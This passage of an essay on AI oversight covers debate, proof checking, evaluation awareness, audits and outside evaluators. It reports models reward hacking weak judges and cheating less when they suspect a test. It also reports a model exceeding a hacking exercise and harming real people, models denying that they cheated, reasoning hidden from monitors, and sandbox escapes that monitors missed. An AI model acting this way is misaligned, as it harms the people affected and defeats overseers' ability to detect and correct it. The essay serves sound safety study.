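The AI judges' results varied widely in the same study. With no belief planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The people and the small models were furthest behind the debaters in ability, but the people improved while Gemma got much worse.

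### When the gap grows

A 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, cited by Elasky and colleagues, measured the effect of the capability gap more directly by comparing four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in skill, but all four games succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

Very weak judges may do better when the two AI systems cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two systems worked through their differences step by step and gave the judge an agreed answer. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but stronger judges did about 3% better with debate. The study tested only one pair of systems, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Cooperation also protects less than rivalry does, since an agreed answer is poor evidence if both systems have made the same mistake.

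A judge who is good enough for a single debate may still be too weak for training, in which an AI system practises against the same judge thousands of times. The system can learn what the judge wrongly approves of, a problem called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied this with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the verdicts of a weaker model, Flash Lite, and used the known answers only to measure progress.

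Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the answers got worse. Kenton and colleagues then added a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong. Peak accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a system trained on the correct answers, but the peak lasted much longer. This matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. Systems fooled an even weaker judge sooner, but an extra round of rebuttal made up for this.

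The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge was too impressed by length. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, which could also stop an honest critic from explaining a complicated mistake.

Even occasional errors by the judge may do a lot of harm in training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, proved that in some learning problems each wrong verdict can cause many wrong answers. A system that would make ten mistakes with a perfect judge can make on the order of fifty if the judge gives five wrong verdicts. This is a worst case for yes-or-no questions in which the system never sees the true answers, so it does not show how often such damage happens in practice.

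### Checking a single system

A person who uses one AI system usually has no opponent to consult. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when such a person can rely on a series of small checks. The user accepts a claim after enough checks have passed and rejects it as soon as one fails. In the paper's example, an organiser checks randomly chosen speakers and rooms against fixed records to find out whether a conference schedule has any conflicts.

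Suppose the schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them. To have at least a 95% chance of finding the broken requirement, the organiser must check 95 of them, which saves almost no work. If the schedule breaks ten, 25 random checks are enough. Random checks therefore save much work only if a false claim is wrong in many places.

More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail by accident. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a perfect schedule passes all 25 checks about 60% of the time, but all 95 checks only about 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that the rates of both errors can be kept below chosen limits, but only if someone already knows how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person makes a mistake. They did not measure either rate in people. In simulations with AI systems in both roles, answers that passed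 questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

Chen and colleagues found a way to avoid debate's assumption that one system is truthful. They consider a long computation that repeatedly consults a black box, such as a human expert or a database. They assume the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small share of the box's answers are wrong. Anyone passing off a false result must therefore falsify more than that share of the answers. If the share is 5%, checking 59 answers at random will miss the deception less than 5% of the time.

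Robustness is a strong assumption. Chen and colleagues use the example of a long legal contract, but a single bad clause can make a contract unacceptable. They suggest asking several people about the same point, which helps if one reader is careless but does little about a bad clause that affects a tiny share of the answers. A random check would probably miss that clause. Earlier work showed that no efficient method of this kind can cover every computation, because some results depend on every answer being right.

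The paper also covers black boxes that follow a simple enough algebraic formula. Two different formulas of this kind disagree almost everywhere, so the checker needs to query the box only once. No one knows of such a formula for human judgment.

Unlike a human witness, an AI system can be reset to its state before a question and asked a different one. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to check an AI system's work. The checker saves the system's state, asks about one part of the work, restores the saved state and asks about another part. The system cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first because it has no record of the first. Police question suspects in separate rooms for the same reason. In a small experiment with an image classifier as the black box, the checker typically queried the classifier about 76 times, while running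 the largest computation directly would have taken up to 67 million queries.

This method also assumes robustness, and it fails if the system has any memory that the checker does not restore to its earlier state. For example, an AI agent could save notes about earlier questions in an external file, so the checker would have to block such channels.

### Correct answers with a hidden purpose

A debate may do harm even when it ends in the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can usually choose among many accurate arguments. For example, someone defending a sound bridge design could keep mentioning the one company able to build it. Maelzel did something similar when he opened the chess machine's doors to show people real machinery.

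Holland and colleagues proved a narrower result than this example suggests. In their model, a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and the judge accepts small inaccuracies. If the true figure is 50%, the debater might report 51% to hint at one thing and 49% to hint at another. Each report is accurate enough to pass, but over hundreds of rounds the pattern can reveal a great deal about a question the judge never asked. They measured how much information the debater passes on, not whether anyone comes to believe something false. A checker can make this harder by looking for a consistent lean across many reports, but that takes more work.

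### Machine-checked proofs

A computer program that checks proofs gives the same result wherever the proof came from, just as a fire assay gives the same result whoever brings the metal. The most popular such program among mathematicians is Lean, which dates from 2013. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof as code, and Lean checks every step against fixed rules of logic. De Moura (2026), the program's creator, says in the talk *Lean* that users need to trust only a small core of the program, and that other programs can check the same proof independently.

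The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how checking proofs by computer helps mathematicians work with people they have never met. It can also help them trust their own work. In 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, still had small doubts about a proof that had obsessed him for much of the previous year, so he challenged others to check it by computer. A team led by Johan Commelin did so with only minor corrections, and without fully understanding the proof.

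A much larger case came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* along with 722 manuscripts written by an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given the model. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by Xena, a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean.

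The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that machine checking prevents such errors, because the three failures came from one mistake and more than half of the manuscripts had no code. A better reason for confidence is that Lean checks every step, and a wrong sign would normally make a step fail.

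Lean code can prove something other than the theorem in the manuscript, much as an assay of Frobisher's first black stone could not show what was in the cargo. In a passage quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38, or 13%, the code does not state the main result. One manuscript concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Xena adds that OpenAI never said the code covered the main results.

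Code that appears to state the right theorem may not mean what its readers think. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem about differences can therefore be true in Lean and false in ordinary arithmetic. An author can also include contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. Lean accepts the proof in both cases because the logic is correct.

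A person therefore still has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the original problem. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it takes someone who knows the subject. Leech and colleagues noted four days after the release that nobody had yet made this comparison for OpenAI's theorems. In November Xena reported that the tests needed for AI-written code had still not been done systematically.

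Checking the proof-checking program itself is easier. Lean, one such program, once had a bug that could have let it accept a false proof, and an AI system rewarded for passing the check has a reason to look for other bugs. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker makes exploiting a bug much less likely to succeed. Someone should also check which axioms the proof assumes, since an author can make any theorem easy to prove by assuming it as an axiom.

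*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that a careless rush to put all of mathematics into this form would probably do lasting damage. For example, a bad definition in a shared library can affect every later theorem that uses it. Mathematicians can look for bad definitions by asking an AI system to prove statements they know to be false, much as Lok could have tested Agnello by giving him ordinary rock. If Lean accepts one of those proofs, a definition or an assumption is probably wrong.

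## Where the comparison with AI fails

Machine-checked proof works because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, but much of the work that laboratories want to hand over to AI has no such agreed standard. Several of the older checks also work less well on AI systems than they did on alchemists and clockmakers, though a few work better.

### Work with no quick test

A mine owner could judge Newcomen's engine by whether it drained his shaft. Nobody can judge alignment research, which tries to make AI behave as people intend, so directly. Yet laboratories hope that AI systems will soon do much of this research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan could fail disastrously even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone.

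Under the plan, each generation of AI helps people assess the next. People have to estimate the probability that the new system is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. Because testing a powerful system where it could do great harm is unsafe, they measure substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how informative these are. They then have to combine many findings that may share the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues call such jobs "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", because they have no clear criteria for success and human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

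A laboratory can average out reviewers' random mistakes by asking more reviewers, but it can't average out a bias they all share. Reward hacking makes this worse, because the mistakes an AI system still makes after training tend to be the ones reviewers miss. An AI system may also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model under test that the test is about scheming.

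Scientists have often recovered from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, and physicists gave the idea up only after later experiments and theory. They had decades to correct the mistake. A laboratory that wrongly approves a dangerous AI system may not be able to correct its mistake, so trials and payment on results, which rely on seeing the outcome, are much less useful here.

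Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He distinguishes three kinds of research: work that aims to raise a score, "normal science" that people check by experiment or mathematics, and conceptual research, where they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. He thinks much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Laboratories could automate this empirical work first, then use a huge amount of it to improve methods for checking conceptual work. For instance, they could study how an AI system's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. He still thinks the plan could easily fail, because the AI systems scheme or because the laboratories lack time or money.

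Both sides agree that experiments are easier to check than philosophy, but they disagree about how far an experiment can be trusted without fuzzy judgement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even an automated search for bad behaviour involves deciding what to look for and how to read the results. Carlsmith's plan seems sound for systems much like those already studied. It is riskier when a new system is far more capable, because someone has to judge whether the old experiments still apply.

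### Models that recognise a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment test.

Anthropic used a stricter measure, looking inside the model for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

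A model's behaviour may change a lot when it is told that it is being tested. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, which cheated in 53% of runs instead of 57%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

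Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in nine out of ten tests and never cheats when it does. If it cheats in 2% of all tests, it cheats in 20% of the tests it takes for real work. In ordinary use it might suspect a test much less often, and the developer could then see up to ten times the rate of cheating found in the tests.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to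 take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning treats the situation as unreal.

Blind tests of ability still work fairly well on a model that knows it is being tested, because that knowledge does not tell it which box holds the pills. The model could fail on purpose, though it could not pass by luck. Knowing about the test weakens inspections of conduct much more, because the model only has to behave differently during the inspection, whereas Bessler had to prepare a room to control his test.

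### Copies are not independent witnesses

Unlike Michael Lok's assayers, a thousand copies of one AI model have the same training and internal settings, so they are likely to miss the same things.

Suppose a checker misses a certain kind of flaw 10% of the time. Three independent checkers would all miss it once in 1,000 cases. But if the checkers are copies of one AI model, and half of the model's misses come from a blind spot that every copy shares, three copies will all miss the flaw about 5% of the time, and a thousand copies will do no better. Replication, expert panels and debate are therefore weaker checks when copies of the same model carry them out.

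Laboratories already rely on such checks. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another's output. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment for its own models. Such a review may well catch mistakes, but it adds little independent support for the assessment.

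Using another company's model should help, though perhaps less than one would hope, because Järviniemi and colleagues found similar failures in models from several companies.

### Who can be punished

A model has no money to lose and cannot go to prison, so the threats that princes made to alchemists would not work on it. Its developer can retrain or delete it, but mostly as a remedy after it has misbehaved. If a model did behave well to avoid retraining, it would have that reason only when it expected someone to notice bad behavior.

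Fines and prison can still deter the people who run a developer, but not if, like sincere alchemists, they believe that a dangerous model is safe. Penalties should work better against acts that managers know about and control, such as hiding a test result or releasing a model before an inspection is finished.

### More output than people can read

In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per flagged transcript, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to do the same.

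The search found no other incidents as serious as the four already known. An earlier automated search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed them while preparing material for an outside evaluator, and only then found the fourth incident. Disclosure is much less useful when nobody has time to read what is disclosed.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for AI-written work understand it. An auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and spends perhaps ninety minutes questioning the people responsible. They get too little notice to catch up on what they don't know, and they cannot have AI answer for them. For each important part, at least one of them must be able to explain it, including how it was built and how it fails. They do not have to explain why the model itself behaves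 as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that.

If they fail, the laboratory must pause the release of anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until they can show that they understand it. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release. Auditors would choose some of the work at random. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one project in 20 would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits.

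The audits would catch supervisors who approve work they have not understood, and the threat of a pause gives laboratories a strong reason to prevent this. But the audits would not show that the work is right. Jonas Schutz could have explained every step of his assay, and his ore still contained almost no gold. The proposal is also untested, so nobody knows how often a rehearsed team could fool an auditor.

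### Rerunning and looking inside

Overseers of AI also have powers that no prince had, such as resetting a model and running it again. AISI's investigators did this to compare Mythos 5's actions with its answers. The model often attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A court can rarely compare a witness's answer with what the witness would do in the same situation.

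Questioning a model directly is not enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in another AISI study cheated on security tasks, and most did not admit it when asked. Rerunning the task gives better evidence because it shows what the model does, whether or not the model admits it.

Researchers can also look inside a model, as Anthropic did when it searched for signs of test awareness, whereas Robert Willis had to work out from the outside what was in the chess-playing Turk. But researchers can have access to every number in a model without knowing what the numbers mean, and a judge who relies on such readings is trusting another instrument that few people understand.

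Many models also write out their reasoning, which people or other models can read, but this check is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, describes mathematics problems that GPT-6 Astra solved without writing any working. The hardest would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models could solve this way would take about six.

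AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that checked only the model's actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor was still useful because it caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

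### Inspectors inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

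METR had written its October review under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, which offers little reassurance about later models.

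METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, was based on much deeper access. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

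The redactions may have a good reason, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point is the most serious, because inspectors who can lose their access have a reason to avoid offending the company.

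Gyges still goes too far in dismissing the arrangement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published after that criticism, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders would have learned less without METR. A second group with no ties to Anthropic should see the same redacted evidence and say whether it agrees.

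### The cryptographers' panel

Outside experts had an easier task that month when Anthropic published AI-produced results on lattice cryptography. Cryptographers designed this kind of encryption to withstand quantum computers, and it relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic sent the results to several cryptographers on 16 November. Two weeks later their panel published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

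The main result was a new quantum attack on the specially structured lattices that two current US standards use. The panel found that breaking even the smallest versions of these standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more computation than the best older attacks need. The attack's advantage appears only as one number in the design becomes very large, and both standards fix that number at 256. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that no practical attack exists, but expected a full assessment to take weeks or months.

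The cryptographers could check more than METR's readers could, because Anthropic had published the papers and the main question was mathematical. They still had to guess how much the attack would improve, and they expected some improvement soon. They allowed for this uncertainty by recommending continuing the move to the new standards, combining codes based on different mathematics, and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace a broken code. The Royal Society's panel showed no such caution when it insisted on pointed lightning rods.

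The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the resources it would need. It was encouraged that Anthropic had found no better attacks on the mainstream codes that would run on ordinary computers. The significance of that finding depends on how hard Anthropic looked, and the panel asked AI laboratories to publish what they had tried, which codes they had failed to break, and how much effort they had spent on each.
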